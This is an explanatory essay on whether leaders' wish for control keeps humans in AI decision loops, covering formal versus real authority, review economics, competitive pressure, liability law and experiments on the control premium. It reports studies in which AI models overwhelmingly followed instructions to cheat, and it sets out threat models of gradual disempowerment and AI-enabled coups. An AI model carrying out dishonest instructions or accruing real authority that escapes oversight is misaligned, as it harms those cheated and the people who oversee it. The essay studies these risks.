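# Does the wish to keep control actually keep humans in the decision loop?

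## What the reassurance claims and how it can be tested

Automated systems trade shares, fly airliners for much of a flight, remove posts from social media, guide missiles and write computer code. Whoever sets one up must choose whether a person approves each action, watches and steps in when something looks wrong, or does nothing. Lawmakers and companies often promise a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine does, as the safeguard against its mistakes.

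Many people expect this safeguard to last without special effort. They reason that people in power, who dislike losing control, will not hand decisions to machines they cannot overrule. This argument, called "the reassurance" here, is a prediction about decision-makers, meaning the people or bodies that choose how to set up and use a system, such as a chief executive, a regulator or a commander.

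### The argument at its strongest

Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave a short version of this reassurance in 2022. He was responding to a survey of experts by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported in *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023). Atkinson said that technology has always been a tool under human control and that he saw no reason for that to change. He said that people will be able to override the machine in most cases, and that a company whose system does not improve lives will find no buyers for it.

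Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the commercial side of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A business that lets AI run a whole task unsupervised saves money but can no longer see what is going wrong. They expect the resulting risks to act as a "natural check" on ceding too much control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Their analysis excludes military AI.

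Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research group Forethought, applies the argument to the most powerful people. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) responds to the claim that humans could gradually lose influence as institutions come to need them less. If AI systems do what their owners intend, Davidson sees little reason why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost their own power. They could ask a truthful AI where their choices were leading, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. Davidson grants that everybody else might lose a great deal of power along the way, so his version offers most readers little reassurance. He also wrote out the best opposing case he could and found it more convincing than he had expected.

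Defenders of the reassurance can also point to past experience. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) sets out the opposite view, that decisions pass to machines wherever competence, cost or speed matters. The main counterargument it lists is that people already own software that far outperforms them at its task, and owning it has not generally disempowered them.

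Put together, this is a serious argument. It still needs three things to be true:

1. Decision-makers want control.
2. Their wish leads them to keep a person in the loop.
3. That person has real control over what happens.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

The claim that decision-makers want control looks the safest of the three. Ordinary users seem to want it too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve (2026)* found that people judge how much work to give an AI separately from who should make consequential decisions. But control brings blame, and some people would rather get the result without being held responsible for it. Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar at American University, said in the same Pew canvass that part of AI's social function is arguably to help powerful institutions avoid accountability.

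*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives this some support. It paid 597 people according to the die rolls they reported, one cent per pip. Among those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll. A third group only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% of them chose full accuracy. The stakes were very small, and a die-roll task differs from a boardroom decision. Still, the people with the dial got more of what they wanted by giving the machine less specific instructions.

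Wanting control need not lead to keeping a person in the loop, either. Narayanan and Kapoor are generally optimistic about control, but they argue that in most settings, having a person approve every action sacrifices so much of the benefit of automation that the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. A decision-maker who sincerely wants control could accept that advice and take the person out of each decision. Whether the people who stay have any influence is a separate question that requires some definitions.

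### In, on and out of the loop

An online shop that uses software to judge refund claims could involve a clerk in three ways. If the software recommends an answer and no money moves until the clerk approves it, the clerk is a human in the loop. If the software pays or refuses by itself while the clerk watches a screen and can stop a payment before it leaves, the clerk is a human on the loop. If the software pays within a second and the clerk finds out from the weekly statement, the clerk is a human out of the loop, because nobody can step in before the payment is made, even if the shop later asks for its money back.

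The clerk is the operator, the person who works with the system case by case. The shop's manager, who chose the software and its settings, is the decision-maker.

Debates about weapons often use the term "human-in-the-loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 definition from Human Rights Watch, which applied the term to weapons that could select targets and deliver force only on a human command. DiNapoli also remarks that finding a place for humans in or on the loop gives people some comfort about who is accountable.

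The reassurance can depend on which decision one has in mind, because nobody can say whether a human is in the loop without specifying the decision. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a missile that guides itself to its target after a pilot fires it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, if the shop's manager tells the software to pay every claim under £30, the manager has decided the rule, but no person decides the individual claims.

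### Formal and real control

If the clerk is in the loop for every claim and has an "overrule" button, the clerk has formal control, which is the recognised right to decide or to overrule the machine. Real control is actual influence on the outcome, and it requires time, information, skill and the willingness to say no.

The clerk might instead have to handle a thousand claims in an eight-hour shift, which leaves just under 29 seconds for each. The software might show its verdict but hide the customer's photographs, and the clerk might have to give a written reason only when overruling it. The button would still work, so the clerk would have the same formal control as before, but very little real control.

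*The social consequences of AI delegation (2026)* describes supervised systems that decay in this way, and proposes asking whether the human has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. Extra time may not be enough to restore the clerk's judgment. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions (2026)*, a system can shift a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility even when that person formally makes the final decision. A clerk who sees "refuse" first may look at the photographs for reasons to refuse. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

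Moving the clerk from approving to watching creates other problems. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* points out that people tune out when they supervise a machine that mostly runs itself, and that many systems act too fast for anyone to challenge them. The person can then be there mainly to take the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)* warns against this arrangement, which it calls a "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The expert has no meaningful control over the outcome but is liable for it. Liu and Xu (2025) therefore define meaningful human control as more than a right to operate the system, and require understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility that others can trace.

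Nobody can therefore judge the safeguard by looking at the clerk alone. *Humans in the Loop (2023)*, a US law review article, argues that policymakers should stop carelessly adding a person to a machine and instead regulate the combination. For the shop, that means counting the wrong refunds that get past both the software and the clerk.

Decision-makers can lose real control too. In a reply to Davidson's post, one commenter gave the example of the British tax office, which collects revenue in the king's name. Its predecessors did the same in the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in the taxes and could spend the proceeds. Today the king has almost no such control. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers gradually and quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. The monarchy does show that formal and real control can separate completely,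 but this objection makes it weak evidence that the powerful fail to notice when they are losing control.

### When a manager gains control by removing the clerk

So far we have treated the manager and the clerk as one side, "humans", and the machine as the other. The reassurance depends on the manager and the clerk being on the same side, but in many workplaces they are not.

In the shop, one clerk refunds a widower who missed the deadline by a week, while another delays claims from customers who shout. Refunds therefore depend on the temperaments of a dozen clerks as well as the manager's policy. Software that applies the policy to every claim gives the manager more control over refunds than the clerks ever did, so here the wish for control takes the clerks out of the decision loop.

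Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur and chair emeritus of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described real jobs of this kind to Pew. He said customer-service agents work from orders and scripts that leave them little agency, and he expected AI to replace them once it was capable and cheap enough. Ben Waber, who runs a workplace analytics company, made the more general point that the humans who go on controlling these systems will be "the humans with power within those organizations".

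Decision-makers gain from delegating to AI partly because it rarely refuses. In a later study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, and 975 others acted as human agents who earned money for following them. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. The models were from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the gap may well have changed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance with instructions to cheat but usually did not end it.

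The same conflict also arises well beyond shops. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) treats officials and soldiers who refuse or stall unlawful orders as a check on governments. Its example is the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. Replacing such people with obedient AI would remove that check. A footnote extends the point to companies, where the need for a large human staff has limited what any one person at the top can do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, describes the extreme case, in which a head of state with fully autonomous forces might not need any soldier's consent.

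Operators can use their discretion badly, as the clerk who punishes shouting customers does. But a leader's wish to keep control cannot guarantee that an operator stays in the decision loop if the leader finds that operator's independence inconvenient.

### What experts expected in 2022

Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center and Elon University ran a survey asking whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed to let humans easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. They emailed more than 10,000 invitations, and 540 people took part. Respondents had to choose yes or no, and 56% said no.

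These figures record opinion at one date and should not carry much weight. People chose whether to take part and could pass the link on to others, and Pew warns against projecting the results onto any wider group. Among the 342 who named a main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers and only 5% were entrepreneurs or business leaders, so the canvass included few of the people whose wishes the reassurance is about. The 44% figure is also imprecise, because Pew's account of its methods describes this group as people who "hope or expect" that humans will be in control, which does not separate hope from expectation.

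Respondents who answered no said that powerful interests have little incentive to give individuals control, that people prefer convenience, and that the systems are too complex and change too fast for users to assert themselves. Heather Roff, a scholar of military technology, wrote that people grow lazy about supervising machines. Paul Jones, an information scientist, made a similar observation about search engines, where users can override the defaults but don't.

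Those who answered yes expected regulation, new norms and better digital skills to bring the technology under control, as they believed had happened before. They also thought companies would protect human agency because customers would insist on it. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that laws would set high standards for human oversight and that systems that fell short would be shut down. A third common theme on this side, though it barely supports a yes, was that people would have more agency in some cases and less in others, depending on who owned the tool.

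The two camps disagree less than it appears from the numbers, because the question was about ordinary people's control over their own lives. Someone could answer no while believing that chief executives will keep firm control of their machines, as Waber more or less did. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected society to ask "which humans are in control" and whether they understand the systems they operate.

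One anonymous author doubted that humans were in control even in 2022, and named Wall Street and airline cockpits as places where they were not. This claim can be checked now, unlike a forecast for 2035.

### Four questions for each case

Checking it in any industry means asking the same things each time:

- Who can stop the system, and can they do so before it acts?
- How much time and information do they have?
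- How often do they step in?
- What kept them there, or removed them: preference, law, organised labour, speed, cost or convenience?

The rate of intervention alone doesn't measure how carefully people check a system's decisions. A clerk who overrules one refund decision in a thousand may be working with excellent software or may have stopped reading. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many of the thousand decisions the software got wrong.

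The reason a person stays in the loop also matters. If a shop keeps its clerks because the law requires a person to review each refusal, that doesn't test the manager's wish for control. The law may reflect the wish of a regulator, who is also a decision-maker, but it doesn't help customers in countries without such a law. A union contract that protects the clerks' jobs isn't evidence of what the manager wants either. The strongest support for the reassurance comes from cases in which a decision-maker was free to drop the operator and would have saved money or time by doing so, but still kept a person with real control. Cases in which decision-makers said they wanted a person in charge and were free to keep one, but removed the person anyway, count most against it.

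## Why wanting control may or may not be enough: the theory

Economists have studied how a boss can keep the right to decide and still lose control, and they explain it in terms of information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) put this explanation in a mathematical form that researchers now apply to AI. Its terms "formal authority" and "real authority" match formal and real control as defined above, except that the person who may lose real control is the boss.

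### How an uninformed boss ends up approving

Suppose the shop's manager asks an employee to find a new supplier. Many firms apply, and at first nobody can tell them apart. One would earn the shop the most. Another would suit the employee best, perhaps because it involves less paperwork. At least one would be a disaster for both of them. The model then runs in four steps:

1. The employee looks into the candidates. He either learns everything about them, with probability *e*, or learns nothing. More effort raises *e*.
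2. The manager does the same and succeeds with probability *E*. Her time is costly, and near-certainty costs far more than a rough idea.
3. The employee, if he has learned anything, recommends the supplier he likes best.
4. The manager decides, and she may overrule him.

If the manager knows the facts, she picks the best supplier for the shop, whatever the employee recommended. If she doesn't, picking at random risks a disastrous supplier, and picking nobody earns nothing. She approves the employee's choice because what suits him partly suits the shop, so his choice earns it something on average. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is sensible for an uninformed boss.

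They write *B* for the profit from the shop's best supplier, and *α* for the share of that profit that the employee's favourite brings in on average. The manager can then expect:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of her own effort

Suppose *B* is $100,000, *α* is 0.8, and the employee learns the facts 90% of the time and the manager 20%. The shop follows the manager's own choice in 20% of cases and the employee's in 72%. In the other 8%, neither learns the facts, and the shop keeps its old supplier. The manager has formal control over all of these decisions but real control over 20% of them.

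A manager who minds this could put more effort into learning the facts herself. Knowing them, instead of relying on the employee, is worth (1 − *eα*)*B* to her, or $28,000 here. She has less reason to check when the employee is better informed and his interests are closer to hers. If he is informed 99% of the time and his favourite brings in 99% of the best profit, knowing the facts is worth only about $2,000 to her.

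Bosses with many subordinates also check each one less. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because employees put more work into proposals when the boss is too busy to override them. When a decision is urgent, the boss also checks only briefly, and if she trusts the employee enough, she approves the proposal without checking it.

Formal control still gives the manager some power in this theory. If the employee can prove that a supplier is not the disastrous one, she can sometimes refuse to sign until he does, even though she knows nothing herself. She can also let him act first and reverse his decision later at some loss to herself, which puts her on the loop rather than in it. She will then step in only when the damage exceeds that loss.

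If software replaces the employee, the information gap remains, but the boss gains less by leaving the software alone because it needs no encouragement to take initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI that supports managers' decisions. Even if it only gives advice, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models such a system formally and concludes that its influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-launch check that no single answer can do much harm would therefore miss influence that builds up with use.

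### Who should have the final say, a person or an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that uses a person and an AI for the same decision, where the boss chooses which of them has the final say. The AI finds the boss's preferred option with a fixed probability and costs nothing extra to run. The person has other interests. A truck driver, for example, may want to go through a friend's town for lunch, but may cope better than the AI with an unusual street layout around construction work.

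People investigate less when the AI has the final say, because their work then matters only when the AI comes up with nothing. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". People also put in less effort with a good AI even when they have the final say, because they can fall back on its recommendation.

This can make a mediocre AI worse than none. In a simple version of their equations, a person working alone always finds an option that brings in 80% of the best possible profit, so without an AI the firm earns 80 out of 100. If an AI that knows the answer half the time has the final say, the person's effort falls by half and the firm earns 70, with 50 coming from the AI and 20 from the person. The AI has to know the answer more than 75% of the time for the firm to earn more than it would without one.

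Firms therefore have a commercial reason to leave people in charge, or even to use a weaker AI than they could, because people then keep putting in effort. In one odd variant, the firm gains from an AI whose recommendations its staff dislike, because they work harder to avoid them. But this reason disappears as the AI approaches perfection. In this model, a boss who cares only about getting her own way then hands the decision to the AI, because it is aligned with her aims and the employee is not. Athey and colleagues mostly assume this alignment, which a real AI might not have.

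### What it costs to have a person check

Both models describe a single decision. A firm that automates usually faces thousands or millions of similar ones, and must choose whether a person should approve each. Review pays if:

(machine error rate × chance of catching the error × harm) + value placed on control > review cost + delay cost

Suppose an insurer's software gets 1% of claims wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error does $1,000 of harm. Review then prevents an average of $5 of harm per claim. If the reviewer's time and the delay together cost $3 per claim, review is worth its cost even if the insurer places no value on control.

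If better software brings the error rate down to 0.1%, review prevents only $0.50 of harm per claim and still costs $3. The insurer will then keep its reviewers only if it values control at more than $2.50 per claim, or $2.5 million a year on a million claims. The net cost of keeping them can't exceed the $3 spent on review, so an insurer that valued control at more than $3 per claim would keep its reviewers however good the software became.

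The chance of catching an error matters as much as the error rate. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors only breaks even, so the catch rates measured in the experiments described later are directly relevant to whether firms will pay for review.

Reviewers do a similar calculation for themselves, but a missed error that costs the insurer $1,000 may cost them nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a change to a program as a cost-benefit decision. It cites research in which people engaged more in checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

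Review can also take more work when the machine does more of the task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that oversight works for a narrow tool because the person adds context and judgment that the tool lacks. A general-purpose system automates the person's own analysis, so checking it properly can mean redoing that analysis. The organisation then gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes the checking.

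But the insurer can also review only some claims. Suppose the overall error rate is 0.1% and half of all errors fall in an unusual 2% of claims that the software can flag. The error rate among those claims is 2.5%, so reviewing one costs $3 and prevents an average of $12.50 in harm. Reviewing any other claim prevents an average of about 26 cents in harm. Even an insurer with no interest in control would therefore keep a person reviewing the unusual claims but not the others.

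### What a competitor changes

So far, the insurer could pay for control if it wanted to, but a competitor may make that harder. In the table, two hypothetical firms each choose whether to keep human reviewers or automate fully. The first number in each pair is Firm A's profit and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B keeps humans | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps humans** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
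| **Firm A automates** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

A firm that automates alone takes customers from its slower, more expensive rival. If both automate, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and both have more errors to pay for.

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 6 by automating and 5 by keeping its own. If B automates, A earns 3 by automating and 1 by keeping its reviewers. Each firm earns more by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and earn 3, although both would prefer the 5 they would each earn if both kept their reviewers.

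A penalty of 3 for automating reverses this. A firm that automates alone now earns 3 instead of 6, and two firms that both automate each earn nothing. Keeping the reviewers is then better whatever the other firm does, as it is with any penalty above 2. With a penalty between 1 and 2, a firm will do whatever it expects the other to do, so trust between them matters.

A strong enough wish for control could replace the penalty, but only if both firms have it. If only A has it, A keeps its reviewers and earns 1 while B earns 6, and A may not survive to keep acting on its preference. The New York Stock Exchange faced this kind of pressure when it lost market share to faster electronic rivals.

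*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar dilemma mathematically for a market with many firms. The damage in that model comes from laid-off workers who stop spending, rather than from lost oversight, so the model supports the structure of the game but not these particular numbers. The paper also finds that talking doesn't help, because each firm still gains by automating even if every firm acknowledges that restraint would raise profits. Davidson's few dozen leaders would therefore need a deal they could enforce on one another.

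### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning about competition to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, as even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and this need limits how badly they can treat people.

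AI would weaken the second reason by doing the work, and that would weaken the first reason too. For example, a strike has little force if the employer can run the business without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that rely less on people's work to oil states, which get more of their revenue from oil than from taxes and so have less need to answer to the public.

No decision-maker has to want this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. Firms and workers who expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes further automation more attractive. Politicians might still formally make decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment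 in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same end point, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the voters and the state that one would expect to restrain them before things got that far, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. Redistribution has a drawback too, because a state that supports its citizens out of AI profits gains leverage over them while they lose leverage over the state.

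The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the argument but thinks it needs another premise, that owners will let AI systems act autonomously because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. He adds it because the economist Tyler Cowen, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumes that humans will own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz also doubts that compulsory human oversight would help, because the overseers may not understand what is happening and may know that they will lose their jobs if they slow things down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts a less dramatic first stage, in which people lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems.

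John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar worry in a short talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He assumed that developers succeed in making AI do basically what they intend. If AI outperforms people at nearly all jobs, he said, there will still be strong economic incentives to let it run companies, and possibly militaries and governments. Such companies could move much faster than those run by people. They would also be easier to manage, since AI doesn't need the same motivation or pay as people.

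Schulman suggested building AI systems that stop and ask for approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The AI would have to explain the costs and benefits, teach the person any necessary background, and perhaps quiz them to check that they understood, rather than just let them click "okay".

This proposal aims at real control, but it would be expensive. Suppose it raised the insurer's catch rate to 90% and the cost of a review to $15. At an error rate of 0.1%, a review would prevent only $0.90 of harm on average for an ordinary claim. For a decision where an error would do $1 million of harm, it would prevent $900 on average, which easily justifies the cost. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. He thought an even more serious flaw was that regulators would be pressured to stop AI from doing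 work it should be allowed to do. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which he said still have conductors because their union lobbied for it.

### Why careless automation may be bad business

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute profits like those in the table above. If poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes, a firm that automates carelessly might earn 4 instead of 6, while its careful rival still earns 5 instead of dropping to 1. Both firms would then keep control without losing profit.

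Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and relatively open about safety, leads the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. It lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these differences in success, though they leave the case of a fourth company, Tesla, open. Four companies are a small sample. Cruise also fell behind largely because a regulator stepped in, so the example is better evidence about markets with a regulator than about markets alone.

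Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and market forces did not align the companies' revenues with the public benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace harm to a product. People usually can after a car crash, but researchers still disagree about the effects of social media.

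They also argue that organisations adopt AI slowly. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions drew on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

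Organisations also take time to change. The productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Those figures are now more than two years old. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events have already falsified some of the claims about how slowly developers turn AI into products, since some companies now write very little code by hand. This weakens the part of the argument about building software more than the part about laws and working habits, which Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Slow adoption gives people time to notice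 mistakes and make rules, but it does not by itself mean that people will still be making decisions once adoption is complete.

### The argument from liability

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as markets. They observe that races to cut corners on safety were common in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, because companies could leave other people to bear the consequences. They argue that the races ended once regulation forced companies to bear those consequences themselves.

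Liability law can give a firm a reason to check its software, even if nobody there cares about control, by making the firm pay for all the harm it causes. In the insurer's case, each error does $1,000 of harm and review costs $3 per claim. At a 1% error rate, review saves the insurer $0.50 per claim if it pays only $100 of that harm, and $5 if the law makes it pay the full $1,000.

Aghion and Tirole discuss the legal principle that when a subordinate cannot afford to pay for damage, the superior who had the power to intervene should also be responsible. Software has no money, so under this principle its owner would be responsible. But they also report growing support among legal specialists for tying liability to real authority, which would make directors or parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities. For AI, such a rule could reward a company with lower liability for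 giving each reviewer more to oversee.

The law is often weaker than this argument requires. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, a US law review article, Tschider finds very few legal options when companies create unsafe AI products. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

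The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed that requirement for many systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), whether the human fallback is real will depend mainly on private contracts, if on anything.

A legal duty to include a person may also not give that person control. The Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication, objects that such rules falsely assume the person can intervene. It would require developers to show that their systems are robust, and would add duties to monitor products after sale and report failures.

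Making an insurer liable for harm gives it a different incentive from requiring it to employ a reviewer. An insurer that pays for every error wants fewer errors, however it gets them. Liability therefore gives it a reason to keep the reviewer if the reviewer makes the results better, but one more reason to remove the reviewer if the software does better alone.

### The assumption that separates the two sides

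The two sides agree on a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, and that a firm that has people approve every action will often lose to a less careful one. Kulveit and colleagues accept that each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

The main disagreement is over whether people will still improve the decisions of advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, in most work, AI alone will not do much better than people who use AI. They treat chess as an exception, since a human paired with a chess computer can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few important tasks are like chess. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and most other business. On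 that view, people running a company would have much less to add to the AI's decisions, as in chess.

A company loses money if it removes people who improve its decisions, so the wish for profit and the wish for control both give it a reason to keep them. But if people don't improve the decisions, the company has to pay to keep control while its rivals do not. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on the consequences of mistakes falling on whoever made them, as mostly happened with self-driving cars and mostly did not with social media.

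No model can settle whether wanting control is enough to keep it, because the model's builder chooses the error rates and profits that determine the result. Real control is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that, even for military AI alone, researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines it.

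The two-firm game also cannot show that a loss of control is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A firm that regrets automating could hire reviewers again, provided that people with the necessary skills still exist and the firm can still afford them despite competition.

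Every calculation here assumes how much people value control. Only experiments can show whether people would give up $2.50, or anything at all, to make a decision themselves.

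## Experiments and surveys on how much people want to keep control

In laboratory experiments, people pay a modest amount on average to keep control of a decision, though many pay nothing.

### The price people put on control

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet on a quiz. In each bet, a participant could stake her winnings on answering one question correctly herself, or on a partner answering a different question correctly. She had already estimated both chances, so the researchers could tell when she chose the bet she thought less likely to pay. If participants had always picked the bet they thought more likely to pay, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they actually did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected winnings to stay in control. Owens and colleagues call this the control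 premium.

The 2012 working paper version of *The Control Premium*, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, reports on 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main versions of the experiment, participants looked at each of 20 logic questions for 15 seconds, which was long enough to judge its difficulty but usually too short to solve it. For each question, they wrote down the percentage chance that they, or their partner, would later get it right. They then made ten choices between two $20 bets, with their own percentages on the screen.

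Someone who gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55% gives up $1 on average by betting on herself, because five percentage points of $20 is $1. The average premium for control was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on the estimation method. The most common premium was zero, and a few people paid to avoid control.

People kept control mainly when it cost them little money. When the two bets' chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% if they had cared only about money. When the gap was more than 20 points, so that keeping control would cost over $4 on a $20 bet, they almost always took the likelier bet. If people treat machines the same way, they will keep a decision while the machine is only slightly better at it than they are and hand it over once the machine is much better.

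Participants also bet on themselves because they overrated their own chances. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. In the working paper, overconfidence explained about two-thirds of the excess over that half, and the control premium explained the rest. A clear record of a machine outperforming them might correct people's overconfidence, but someone who simply likes to decide could still be willing to pay to do so.

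*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studied a choice similar to a manager's. Participants acting as bosses could keep a decision or hand it to a subordinate, and each named the least effort from the subordinate that would persuade her to hand it over. At that level of effort, the two options should have been equally attractive to her. Participants later valued the same possible payoffs as plain lotteries, in which nobody had a decision to make. Most put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing the decision over, which implies that as bosses they had required extra money to give up the decision.

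Premiums like these are hard to apply to a firm. The insurer in the earlier example would keep paying its reviewers only if it valued control at more than $2.50 per claim. If it earned $20 per claim, a premium of 8% to 15% would be worth between $1.60 and $3, so it might or might not keep them. Its managers would also be spending the shareholders' money rather than their own. That could make them more willing to pay for control than the students were, or less willing if the shareholders were watching costs.

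Chief executives and others who run things may put a higher premium on control than a typical student does, which would support the argument that the wish for control keeps humans in the decision loop. The working paper cites the psychologists Burger and Cooper, who developed a questionnaire in 1979 to measure the desire for control. People who score high on it tend to like leadership roles and prefer to make their own decisions.

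### How little control people settle for

Participants in both experiments chose whether to rely on another person. When the alternative is a machine, people's choice depends heavily on whether they have seen it make mistakes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, summarise an experiment they published in 2015. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and had to rely entirely on either an algorithm or their own judgment. Most of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose it, but those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human. They were less tolerant of the algorithm's small errors than of the human's larger ones. Dietvorst and colleagues call this tendency "algorithm aversion".

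Professionals have shown similar reluctance at work. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions, although decades of research had found algorithms more accurate. On this evidence alone, the case that the wish to keep control will keep humans in the loop looks strong, because people seem ready to give up accuracy to avoid depending on a machine they know to be imperfect.

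Dietvorst and colleagues then looked for ways to overcome this reluctance. In their first new study, 288 people, with an average age of 22, estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

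One group had to use all of the model's estimates unchanged or not use the model at all. A second group could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 estimates with their own. People who could make changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

The second group could change the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles. This was less than the model's average error, so even a participant who knew a student's true rank could not have fully corrected a typical mistake. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the permitted changes and found that it made relatively little difference to how many people chose the model. They concluded that people cared about having some control over the forecast, rather than about having more.

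In a third study, people were about as satisfied with limited changes as with unlimited ones. Being able to make changes also raised their opinion of the algorithm and made them more likely to delegate later forecasts to one.

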